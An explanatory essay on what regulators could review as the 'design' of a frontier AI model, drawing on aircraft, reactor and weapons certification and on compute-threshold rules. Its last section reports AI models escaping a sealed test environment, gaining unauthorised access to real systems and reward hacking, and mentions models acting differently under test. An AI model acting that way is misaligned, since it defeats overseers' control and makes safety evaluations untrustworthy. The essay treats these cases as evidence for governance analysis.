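# What Counts as the Design Under Review for a Frontier AI Model

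## What a frontier model consists of and what a reviewer might inspect

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of data to write, reason, produce software and carry out tasks for its users. Governments have begun to take an interest in these models before their public release because the same abilities could help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The established practice among regulators of aircraft and nuclear reactors is to approve a described design and then control changes to it. An AI developer has no single document or object that is obviously the design. It starts with a plan, runs a long computation that produces a series of very large files, builds a product around one of those files, and keeps changing the product after release.

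### From data to a base model

Developers first make choices about data and architecture, the model's underlying structure. Most leading companies keep these choices private, so the clearest public view comes from *K2-Horizon* (2026), in which a team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published the data, code, logs and intermediate files behind six language models, the largest with about 379 billion parameters. The project is unusually open, but its work follows the same order that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives for general-purpose AI as a whole.

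The K2 team made its main decisions before expensive full-scale training began. It ran small experiments, fitted a rule for how fast models of different sizes should learn, and chose its mix of data by predicting how a full-size model would score on tests. This stage produces a training plan, training code and a dataset (21.6 terabytes for the K2 family). The developer normally holds all three, though a cloud company may own the chips.

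Pre-training, the large first training run, comes next and gives a model its general abilities. The model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and an algorithm improves these predictions by adjusting the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. For a leading model, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but little training in how to behave as an assistant.

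During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at particular moments. The K2 team released 68 checkpoints for its largest model and 380 across the family. The largest model's finished weights take up 758 gigabytes, or two bytes per parameter, and an early checkpoint has the same general form with different numbers. Before moving its larger models to the next stage, the K2 team averaged the last few checkpoints of pre-training, so the weights that went forward did not exactly match the model's state at any moment in the run.

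Checkpoints are valuable, and closed developers guard them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for its model GPT-6 Astra lists checkpoint encryption and stricter isolation among the steps the company took to secure internal development. An outsider needs the developer's cooperation to examine a closed developer's unfinished model.

### Later training and derived models

Post-training is all later training of the same model. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and an automatic procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. Many developers now also use the term "mid-training". *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pre-training and the final specialised training. It also treats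 training as a sequence of phases, each of which starts from the parameters that the previous one produced. On that view, the names of the phases are partly conventional. During mid-training, for instance, the K2 team began training its models on records of AI agents at work, which it could have kept for the final phase.

The sequence can also branch. For its largest model, the K2 team took the last mid-training checkpoint and trained five separate copies by reinforcement learning. It trained one on search, another on tool use, and the others on knowledge work, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while abstaining when appropriate. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one, which took a few minutes, and finished with a round of fine-tuning to fix gaps found in testing. This whole last stage took 13.3 days of training time.

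A developer may therefore hold several versions of what it regards as one model. The final weights are the parameters of the checkpoint that the developer chooses for release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, mentions snapshots from various points in training and a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Anthropic ran most of its reported tests on the final snapshots but gave outside evaluators different iterations, some with training against harmful behaviour and some without. A developer that says it tested the model could mean any of these versions.

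Two further operations produce new files from finished ones. Quantisation stores the weights at lower numerical precision so that the model runs on less memory or cheaper hardware; the K2 release includes 23 such builds. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The student has its own weights and is often a different size, but it gains some of the teacher's abilities. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. A quantised build is an inexact copy of the original model, while a distilled model is a separate model that may come from a different company than its teacher.

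### From weights to a product

Users of a commercial service almost never use a model's weights on their own. The developer, or another company that builds on its model, first adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions placed before the user's input. These instructions can change the model's behaviour considerably without any training. *Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) describes how xAI changed the prompt of its chatbot Grok so that it would not shy away from politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was calling itself "MechaHitler". Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts, while OpenAI and Google treat theirs as proprietary.

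The developer also adds safeguards against harmful use or behaviour. Some are in the weights, because the developer has trained the model to refuse certain requests. Others are outside the weights, such as access limits, monitoring of use, and classifiers, which are separate programs that screen the model's inputs or outputs. The developer may also connect tools, such as web search or code execution, and software that lets the model work through a long task in steps. The developer sets a computing budget, since many models do better on hard problems when they can reason for longer before answering. It may also add routing, which sends a request to one of several models. ChatGPT, for example, combines models of different sizes behind one chat window.

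The deployed system is the weights together with the prompts, safeguards, tools, routing and computing budget used to serve them. Anthropic's releases show that deployed systems can differ even when their weights are the same. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but the company offers Fable 5.1 to everyone, with extra safeguards on subjects such as biology and cybersecurity, and relaxes some of those safeguards in Mythos 5.1 for vetted users. In tests of the previous pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic found that Fable 5 scored about as well as Mythos 5 where its classifiers did not step in, and about as well as an older model, Opus 4.8, where they did. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), a newsletter article on the launch, explains that the service either refused flagged prompts or handed them to Opus 4.8. Tests of Fable 5 on certain topics were therefore partly tests of Opus 4.8.

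A developer can use a system internally, sell access to it over the internet, or publish the weights for anyone to download. In the first two cases, the developer keeps the weights and can continue to change them, the prompt or the classifiers. Once it publishes the weights, the developer cannot patch downloaded copies or make anyone keep the safeguards on.

Outsiders can check only part of this sequence from public documents. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, examined 41 releases from 17 model families against 24 criteria for disclosing how pre-training was done. All were models with downloadable weights, so the sample leans towards the open end of the industry. Every release came with a description of the training stages, and 37 met the criterion for reporting the size of the training data. None met the criterion for giving outsiders access to that data. Several laws depend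 on the amount of computing used, but only two releases met the criterion for reporting it for final training, although some others gave partial figures.

### Trigger, review object and decision

People who argue about reviewing AI models tend to conflate three things. The trigger is the fact that makes a review due. The review object is what a reviewer inspects and what the decision applies to. The decision is what the review permits or forbids, if anything.

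Compute thresholds are the most familiar trigger. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, attached reporting duties to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" above 10^25. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, from the Institute for Law & AI, explains that thresholds are attractive mainly because compute is measurable and a developer can estimate it before training starts, and so learn early whether a rule will apply. The paper also cautions that compute is a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. As methods improve, a model trained below the threshold may be as capable as older ones above it.

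That is a good objection to using compute to trigger a review, but it doesn't affect what a reviewer should inspect once a review begins, since nobody proposes to judge a model safe by its operation count. Toner and Fist, summarizing a series of expert workshops on frontier AI regulation, treated these questions separately. They thought a compute threshold could help identify which models belonged in a government registry, though probably not by itself, because developers would have a reason to account for their compute creatively. The registry would then receive information about the model's data and architecture, its test results, and the developer's security and risk management practices.

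*California SB 53* (2025) illustrates all three elements. The law, in the text kept by the AGORA archive, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. By the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The trigger is therefore the amount of training compute combined with a planned deployment. The public and the state can examine mainly the developer's own account of its model. The state does not decide whether to grant a permit, so the developer can deploy once it has published the report.

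Under the federal *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed in June, the director of the National Security Agency decides, with the help of a classified testing process, whether a model's cyber abilities make it a "covered frontier model". Developers may then voluntarily give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Officials can try the model themselves, but the order does not specify whether "access" means the weights, a version without safeguards or the finished product. It also states that nothing in the relevant section authorises a mandatory licence or preclearance.

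A legislature could keep California's threshold and have inspectors examine the training plan, the final weights or the company's procedures. It could require permission to begin a training run, use a model inside the company, sell access to it or publish its weights. An argument for requiring a licence to train may not support requiring one to publish, and someone who opposes the first requirement may accept the second.

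### An invented example

Tern is an invented model, used here as an example because so much about real models is undisclosed. Its pre-training takes 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, and a reinforcement learning stage takes another 6 × 10^25, for a total of 1.8 × 10^26. The developer then releases Tern as an online service with a system prompt and classifiers, and updates it every month.

Tern passes the European figure one-twelfth of the way through pre-training and the Californian one five-sixths of the way through. (California's definition of a frontier developer applies earlier still, since it includes anyone who has started training and intends to use that much compute.) At the moment when the count reaches 10^26, what exists is a checkpoint of an unfinished base model. It has had no reinforcement learning, there is no system prompt or classifier around it, and no customer will ever use it. A further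 8 × 10^25 FLOP of training is still to come. The trigger has gone off, and the reviewer has yet to settle what to inspect. The candidates, roughly in the order in which they appear, are these:

1. The training plan, in which Tern's developer sets out the architecture, the data and the intended compute before any trained weights exist.
2. The training run, meaning the computation as it actually happens, with its logs, interruptions and changes of course.
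3. The checkpoints saved during pre-training and reinforcement learning, most of which never reach a user.
4. The final weights, taken from the checkpoint that the developer picks for release.
5. The deployed system, which joins those weights to the prompt, classifiers, tools, routing and computing budget, and which any monthly update may alter.
6. The developer itself, whose staff and procedures produce everything else on the list and remain in place when an update replaces it.

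## What "design" means in aircraft, reactor and weapons reviews

Aviation and nuclear regulators settled a similar question long ago. An aircraft model also begins as a plan, passes through prototypes and becomes a fleet of separate machines that airlines repair and modify. A government could have approved any of these, but US regulators based their reviews on a written description of the product, with tests and inspections to show that the description is sound and that real machines match it.

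### The type design of an aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation in the United States, approves a new aircraft model by issuing a type certificate. The agency mainly reviews the type design, which is defined in section 21.31 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*. The type design consists of the drawings and specifications that define the aircraft's configuration, the information on dimensions, materials and processes that defines its structural strength, and the maintenance limits that keep it airworthy. It also includes any other data an inspector would need to judge later aircraft of the same type by comparison.

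The word "processes" means that an aircraft's type design covers more than the finished object. It also includes the method of manufacture where the strength of a part depends on how the factory makes it.

An applicant for FAA certification must submit the type design with test reports and calculations, and must also fly the aircraft. Most aircraft need at least 150 hours of reliability flight tests, or 300 if the turbine engines are of a type that no certificated aircraft has used before. The FAA must then find that both the type design and the physical product meet the rules, and that no feature makes the aircraft unsafe for its category. If a novel feature falls outside the existing standards, the agency writes special conditions for it. The certificate also includes operating limitations, so the approval covers how the aircraft may be used.

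### The certified design of a reactor

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design before construction begins. Section 52.47 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Contents of applications; technical information*, requires the application to contain enough detail for the NRC "to reach a final conclusion on all safety questions associated with the design". The applicant must describe an essentially complete plant, apart from site-specific elements such as the water intake.

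The central document in the application is the final safety analysis report, which describes the plant, gives the limits on its operation and analyses what could go wrong. In one required calculation, the applicant assumes that the core has released radioactive material into the containment building and works out the dose to a person at the boundary of the exclusion area, the controlled zone around the plant. That dose may not exceed 25 rem over any two-hour period. Engineers use a description of the plant and their knowledge of physics to predict how it would behave in an accident before it exists.

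The application also covers the applicant's technical qualifications and the quality assurance programme for the design, so even a review centred on the design includes some aspects of the organisation that produced it.

Certified reactor designs are divided into tiers, as in the rule for Westinghouse's AP1000 reactor (FindLaw copy, as of January 2025). Tier 1, which the NRC has approved and certified, contains the main design descriptions, the acceptance tests for a finished plant, and the assumptions about the site and about connections to the rest of the plant. Tier 2 contains the supporting detail, which the NRC has approved but not certified. A company that builds an AP1000 must comply with Tier 2, but can depart from much of it without asking the NRC first.

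A subset called Tier 2* falls between the two, and a builder needs NRC approval to depart from it. Some of these restrictions expire. The restriction on the structural dimensions of the nuclear island (the group of buildings around the reactor) ends when the plant first reaches full power, but the one on the type of reactor coolant pump remains.

Under the same rule, the NRC cannot demand different equipment or further analysis from a company that uses the certified design, except through the rule's change procedures. A company that has spent years getting a design through review has good reason to want it frozen.

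### The baselines of a weapons programme

US weapons programmes describe a design in three baselines, set at successive stages of development. The functional baseline describes what the whole system must do and how the programme will verify that it does. The allocated baseline divides those requirements among the system's main components. The product baseline contains the detailed design that a factory needs to build the system and inspectors need to accept it.

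For a missile, the functional baseline would include range and accuracy. The allocated baseline would set the guidance unit's share of the permitted error, and the product baseline would contain the drawings, parts lists and software versions. Two audits match this division. A functional configuration audit compares test results with the required performance, and a physical configuration audit compares a built unit with its detailed documentation.

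An aircraft's type design is closest to the product baseline. A functional baseline for Tern, the invented AI model, would list what the model must be able to do and must refuse to do. Many sets of weights could satisfy it. The programme can therefore fix a requirement early, while engineers are still changing what they are building to meet it.

### How a frozen design changes

A frozen design is one that its owner can change only through a procedure that records and classifies each change, and such changes are common. The NRC (2011) amended its 2006 certification of the AP1000 reactor, and the main document in the amended rule was by then at Revision 19.

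The FAA sorts changes to a type design by their effects. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major, apart from a few special categories for noise, emissions and fuel efficiency. The FAA can approve minor changes by an agreed method before the manufacturer sends it any supporting data. For a major change, the manufacturer must supply the data, show that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules, and certify that it has done so.

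Some changes are too large for this procedure. Section 21.19 requires a new type certificate when the change in design, power, thrust or weight is so extensive that the FAA would need a "substantially complete investigation" of whether the aircraft complies. The test depends on how much of the old review the FAA can still use.

Another rule, section 21.101, known as the changed product rule, determines which edition of the safety standards applies to a changed aircraft. A manufacturer normally has to meet current standards, but can often use older ones for areas that the change does not affect, or when the FAA finds that the change is not significant. A change is automatically significant if the aircraft no longer has the same general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider the change together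 with earlier relevant ones, because many small changes can add up to a very different aircraft.

The FAA can also require the certificate holder to submit a revised design when it issues an airworthiness directive, which is an order to correct an unsafe condition. A ban on all design changes would leave known defects in place.

Reactor operators work under a more detailed test, set out in section 50.59 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Changes, tests, and experiments*. An operator may change the plant or its procedures without a licence amendment if the change does not require altering the technical specifications (binding limits in the licence) and meets none of eight criteria. A change meets one of the first four if it would more than minimally increase the likelihood or harm of an accident or equipment malfunction that the safety analysis already covers. It meets one of the next two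 if it could create a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a new result. The seventh protects the design limits of the barriers that hold in radioactive material.

The eighth criterion covers departures from the method of calculation behind the safety analysis. An operator can meet it without changing the plant, since a new and less cautious way of calculating a temperature could make the same equipment look safer than before. The baseline therefore includes the reasoning about the plant as well as the plant itself. The same rule defines "procedures" to include the response times that the safety analysis assumes for human operators.

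The operator makes the first judgement about whether a change needs the NRC's permission. It must keep a written evaluation of each change it makes without permission, and send the NRC a summary at least every 24 months. This saves the regulator a great deal of time, but it depends on operators who understand their own plant and classify changes honestly.

### Checking the built item

Conformity is the match between the item in use and the one the regulator approved. An aircraft manufacturer must check materials, parts and manufacturing processes against the type design. It gives the FAA a statement of conformity for each aircraft or part it presents for testing. It may not alter the item between that check and the test without the FAA's agreement, because the test result might then not apply to the item that was checked.

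The FAA then gives two more kinds of approval. A production approval allows a company to manufacture the aircraft under an approved quality system. An airworthiness approval certifies that an individual aircraft conforms to its approved design and is in a condition for safe operation. The condition requirement is necessary because an aircraft can match every drawing and still be worn or damaged.

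A reactor applicant must propose the inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria that will show that the finished plant conforms to the certified design. The AP1000 rule limits some tests to early plants. It lists a test of natural circulation in the passive cooling system for the first plant only, and tests of the reactor's depressurization system for the first three. Skipping those tests at later plants makes sense only if all the plants conform to the design closely enough for the early results to apply to the later ones.

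### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified under this system, and hundreds of people later died in crashes of the aircraft. Boeing applied in 2012 to certify it as a changed version of the 737 Next Generation, part of a family that the FAA had first certified in 1967. The MAX had larger engines in a different position, which affected its handling. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. MCAS is software that brings the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface on the tail.

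*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the fullest account of how the design and its documents came to differ. The report is by the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Boeing originally designed MCAS for certain high-speed turns. During flight testing, it extended the function to low speeds because the aircraft behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall (a loss of lift when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle). The team's chair, Christopher Hart, described this in his covering letter as an evolution "from a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system".

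Boeing did not update the certification plans or the preliminary safety assessment to describe MCAS's low-speed role. Many of its submissions were revisions of documents for the older 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The reviewers concluded that the FAA's specialists would not have learned from these documents about the system's architecture, its input signals or how far it could move the stabiliser.

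The safety case also assumed that pilots would recognise a malfunction and respond within four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move 1.08 degrees in that time, which should have been easy enough to overcome. A pilot who took eight seconds would face twice the movement. The reviewers found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and they cited research and accident investigations in which pilots had taken much longer. In a later review, the FAA (2021) listed two more safety issues: MCAS used a single sensor to measure the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, and it could reset and issue its command repeatedly.

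MCAS activated on both Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blamed faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report. Republican members did not endorse it, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, and their senior member complained that the investigators had started from their conclusion. The technical team's findings about the documents do not depend on that dispute.

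Boeing and the FAA had followed the changed product rule. The technical team found that the rule worked for separate changes but dealt poorly with cumulative effects and interactions between systems, because a manufacturer could concentrate on the changed areas and the areas they affected. Oversight was also limited. The FAA had delegated much of the work to a Boeing unit of about 1,500 people that acted on its behalf, while the FAA office that supervised Boeing had 45. The agency at first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too.

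A fixed description is still useful. The FAA had a type design and could tell whether an aircraft matched it. The problem was that Boeing changed a function and the safety analysis for the earlier version remained in use. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing an early checkpoint, training the model further and presenting the old results as evidence about the release.

### Whether the same method could work for AI

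A common objection is that frontier AI is too unlike aircraft and reactors for any of this to carry over. The objection depends on three premises about ordinary engineering:

1. A design description lets engineers predict how the finished product will behave.
2. The design stays the same between review and use.
3. Each unit in use matches the design.

If a frontier model meets none of these conditions, a regulator seems to have no design to approve. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) raise this worry when comparing AI regulation with the US Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. They argue that an approval system needs an identifiable thing to regulate, which for medicines is the molecule. A model is harder to identify because its developer and others along the distribution chain can fine-tune it or build new software around it, and it is unclear when the result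 counts as new.

They do not think this makes approval impossible. They point out that the law partly creates the identifiable unit in medicine by defining categories such as the "new molecular entity". Lawmakers could define a unit for AI too, though they would have to choose one of the candidates on Tern's list.

**Matching units.** The third premise holds better for AI than for aviation. Manufactured parts always vary a little, which is why the FAA needs statements of conformity and factory quality systems. A copy of a weights file can match the original in every bit. An inspector can check this with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file. If Tern's developer changed a single parameter, the hash would almost certainly change.

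Exact copies also ease a problem about evidence that Carpenter and Ezell raise. Regulators can pool reports about a drug or a hip implant because the units are comparable. A flaw that testers find in one copy of Tern's weights is in every exact copy, so in this respect a regulator is better placed than the NRC is with its first few AP1000s.

But the hash covers only the file. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would pass the same check and still give some users different answers, because their safeguards differ. A quantised build of Tern would fail the check even if it behaved almost exactly like the original. Someone would also have to confirm that the company's servers were running the approved file. If the regulator is reviewing the deployed system, it also needs a record of everything around the weights. Most of that is software and settings, which a company can also record exactly.

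The second premise, that the design stays fixed, is not true of aircraft. Boeing redesigned the MAX's flight control software after the crashes, and the FAA set up a technical advisory board to evaluate the new version. Unlike a weights file, aircraft also wear out. Tern changes every month because its developer decides to update it. A law could require the developer to classify each update and hold the larger ones for review. Regulators have begun to adapt their change rules for machine-learning components in aircraft, cars and medical devices. Whether Tern can be kept stable is a separate question from whether the added safety would justify slower updates.

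Published weights are a harder case because anyone can download and modify them. Outside companies also modify aircraft, but they need the FAA's approval, and a modified aircraft is much harder to hide than a modified model file. A freeze on a model with published weights would restrict the developer's later versions but do little to restrict versions made by others.

Changes to an AI model are also harder to classify than changes to an aircraft. The aviation rules let a manufacturer show that a change and the areas it affects are safe, without re-examining the rest of the aircraft. This works fairly well because a seat and a fuel pump are separate parts with known connections. A round of further training can alter all of Tern's parameters at once, and engineers have no drawing showing which abilities depend on which parameters. A reviewer therefore has little basis for declaring part of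 the model unaffected. Even with drawings, engineers can misjudge how far a change reaches, as they did with MCAS. AI would need its own tests of when a change matters, but reactors did too, and their eight criteria are very different from the FAA's definition of a minor change.

**Prediction.** The first premise gives the objection most of its force. Tern's weights specify the model more exactly than any set of drawings specifies an aircraft, but an engineer who reads them learns very little about what Tern will do. Developers can forecast some things, as the K2 team did with test scores, but a predicted score falls far short of showing which dangerous tasks a model could help with.

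Other regulators also approve products whose behaviour they cannot fully predict from a description. The FAA requires hours of flying as well as calculations, and drug regulators require trials in animals and people. Hart warned in his letter on the MAX that as aircraft systems become more complex and interact in unforeseen ways, compliance with every regulation does not necessarily ensure safety. So the first premise fits reactors better than medicines or modern aircraft, and an approval system can work without it if the tests are good enough.

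Tests for AI may not be good enough. Carpenter and Ezell argue that drug trials work partly because regulators know most of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often they occur. Evaluators of AI models have no comparable list. Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behaviour, tends to cover dangers people have already imagined. Carpenter and Ezell also cite the concern that training could teach a model to behave well in tests but differently in use, which isn't a problem with drugs or fuel pumps.

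A regulator could therefore identify a frontier model exactly and control changes to it, but would have to rely on tests of the trained model far more than the NRC relies on tests of a finished plant. This makes early approval much harder to justify. At the stage when the NRC can certify a reactor, Tern's developer has only a training plan. Nobody can calculate from that plan how much the finished model would help someone build a weapon, the way a reactor engineer can calculate the radiation dose at the site boundary.

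## Reviewing the training plan and the training run

A training plan is the earliest thing a regulator could review. Tern's plan would set out the model's architecture, the sources and mix of its data, the compute budget, the intended post-training and a forecast of the finished model's abilities. The training run is what the developer and its computers actually do. It includes the data that reached the model, the behaviour that reinforcement learning rewarded, and every crash, restart and change to the plan. Once a run is over, a reviewer can study it only through what the developer kept, such as logs, code and checkpoints.

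A reviewer can learn from the plan roughly how large the model will be, whether its data will include material such as hacking exercises, how the developer will guard the weights, and when it will pause training to run tests. Records of the run let the reviewer check whether the developer followed the plan. They can also reveal mistakes in training that would make later test results misleading.

### Notice before training in the European Union

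European law already gives a regulator some information at the planning stage. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks, when a general-purpose model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP or when it becomes known that it will. Because developers reserve their chips well in advance, the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call for them to estimate the total before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above the threshold, the two weeks begin then. If it is below, the developer must keep monitoring its actual and expected use of compute in case the total rises above it. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them, and it has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

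A basic notification is short, giving the compute estimate to two significant figures and describing how the developer arrived at it. The developer has to provide much more if it wants to argue that its model, despite the compute, does not belong in the AI Act's class of models with "systemic risk". The Commission then expects actual or forecast test results, and strongly advises the developer to include the architecture, the number of parameters, the data processing methods and the tools it expects the model to use. Together, these details are close to a full training plan. Planned safeguards do not help the developer's argument, because the Commission regards them as ways to manage a risk that still exists.

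If the Commission accepts the argument, the developer must notify it again when the facts behind the decision change substantially, so the submission serves as a simple baseline for judging later changes. But the decision only settles which duties apply. The Commission does not license the run, and the developer can start it without waiting for an answer. According to the European Commission's published answers to common questions, its AI Office can later request technical documentation on the training process, data and compute. The office can therefore ask about the run as well as the plan.

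### The estimate for Tern

For pre-training, engineers commonly use a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction, takes about two (a multiplication and an addition). The backward pass, which computes how to adjust the parameters, takes about four more.

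The Commission gives this formula for "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token. Many large models use only some of them at a time, and for those models N should be the number of active parameters. Tern has 4 × 10^11 active parameters and trains on 5 × 10^13 tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This covers pre-training only. In reinforcement learning, the model also generates its own attempts at each task, so the formula fits poorly and counting chip time would work better. Adding Tern's 6 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning gives 1.8 × 10^26, or 18 times the European threshold.

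To estimate compute from hardware, the developer multiplies the number of chips, the seconds of use, the peak speed of each chip and the average share of that speed achieved. Suppose Tern's developer has 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the figure the Commission uses for Nvidia's H100. Pre-training takes 56 days if the chips average 50% of peak speed and 70 days if they average 40%.

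In the 56-day case, Tern passes 10^25 FLOP on the fifth day. If the law only required notice within two weeks of that moment, the developer could wait until a third of pre-training was over. Because the duty begins when the developer knows the model will pass the threshold, the Commission should hear much earlier.

The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes to be accurate within 30%. This margin does not affect whether Tern exceeds the European and Californian thresholds, since even the low end of its range, 1.26 × 10^26 FLOP, is above both. But the developer of a smaller model might report 8.5 × 10^24 FLOP, expecting to stay below the European threshold, and then exceed it by using 1.1 × 10^25.

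### What counts as training compute

The arithmetic is easy once everyone agrees on what to count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) lists several cases in which people could reasonably disagree about what to count.

**Synthetic data.** Developers often train a model on text written by another model. The Commission counts the compute used to generate this text, including any text the developer discarded, unless the text is publicly accessible. Suppose Tern's developer uses a model of Tern's size to write 10^13 tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating text requires only forward passes, so this takes about 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^13, or 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which nearly reaches the European threshold by itself. If the rule counted only the text the developer kept, the figure would be a tenth as large.

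The treatment of distillation is more generous. The developer of a student model need not count the compute that went into training the teacher.

**Failed runs.** Large runs often crash, and the developer restarts them from an earlier checkpoint. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the repeated work should count twice. The Commission's guidelines do not mention this case. Their general rule is to count compute that contributed to the model's abilities, which would seem to exclude work that the restart erased. They do exclude exploratory research that helps only by teaching the developer's staff.

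If a future model keeps learning while people use it, a regulator might have to count all the compute used to run it. Almost any popular model would then eventually pass the compute threshold, which would no longer separate more capable models from less capable ones. The AI Act's recital on counting compute refers to work done before deployment, but the Commission tells developers to monitor compute throughout a model's life.

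**Research by AI.** A developer could use a model above the threshold to discover a more efficient architecture, then use that architecture to train a second model with much less compute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should inherit the first model's status, and what should happen if human researchers also contributed to the discovery.

Regulators can answer all these questions, as the Commission has begun to do, but different governments may choose different answers. The same model could then cross a threshold in one place and not in another. Developers also have a reason to prefer whichever method gives a lower total.

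Ball and Ramakrishnan's more basic objection is that a model can be capable without using much training compute. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which it had trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering, and o1-mini, a much smaller version that could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. In the same month, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan judge that the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. A count of training compute also leaves out the computing time that models like o1 use to answer a question.

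They conclude that regulation should apply to large developers instead of particular models. The example also shows the limits of judging a training plan by its compute budget, which is one of the easiest parts to check. A reviewer who relied on it would have ranked o1-mini well below less capable models.

### Requiring approval before training

Some proposals would require permission as well as notice. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) discusses licences for deploying frontier models and possibly for developing them. SB 1047 would have required a developer to write a safety plan before training a covered model, explaining how it would test for and reduce the risk of mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. But the developer could then have started training without the state's approval.

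The main argument for acting so early is that a model can cause harm before its release. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A mistake had left an outside company's test environment connected to the internet. OpenAI had already disclosed that its models used an unknown vulnerability to escape from a sealed environment during an evaluation. A regulator that waits for a request to release the model would be too late to prevent incidents like these, and too late if someone stole the weights during training.

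One objection is that plans change, often for good reasons. The K2 team finished with a round of fine-tuning to fix gaps it had found in testing, and it could not have specified those fixes in advance. Anthropic made a bigger change in February 2026, when it discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking (earning a reward without really completing the task). The model had started to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty.

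In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month while it rebuilt the underlying software. These environments are the tasks and scoring rules it uses in reinforcement learning. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults. A regulator that had approved the original plan would surely have wanted Anthropic to depart from that plan.

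A regulator could treat the plan as a frozen design and require permission only for important changes, but it would need a way to recognise them. A reactor already has a safety analysis that covers accidents, so the NRC can ask whether a change makes an accident more likely. Tern's plan has no similar analysis of how a new training task would affect the model, so the regulator would have to examine many small changes or trust the developer to identify the important ones.

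Another objection is that forecasts may miss a dangerous ability. Extrapolating from smaller models, as the K2 team did, can work well for averages, such as a score over thousands of questions. But a danger may depend on one narrow ability, such as solving a difficult step in making a pathogen, and Tern's average score could rise exactly as forecast whether or not it gains that ability. Post-training may also bring out abilities that the developer did not see in its smaller models.

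Predicting bad behaviour is even harder. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that researchers disagree about how to measure properties such as a tendency to deceive, and that these properties are most likely to appear during training, when they are hardest to assess. In a later account of the security incidents, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits of the finished model had not revealed such severe misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions). A reviewer with only the training plan would have had even less chance of predicting it.

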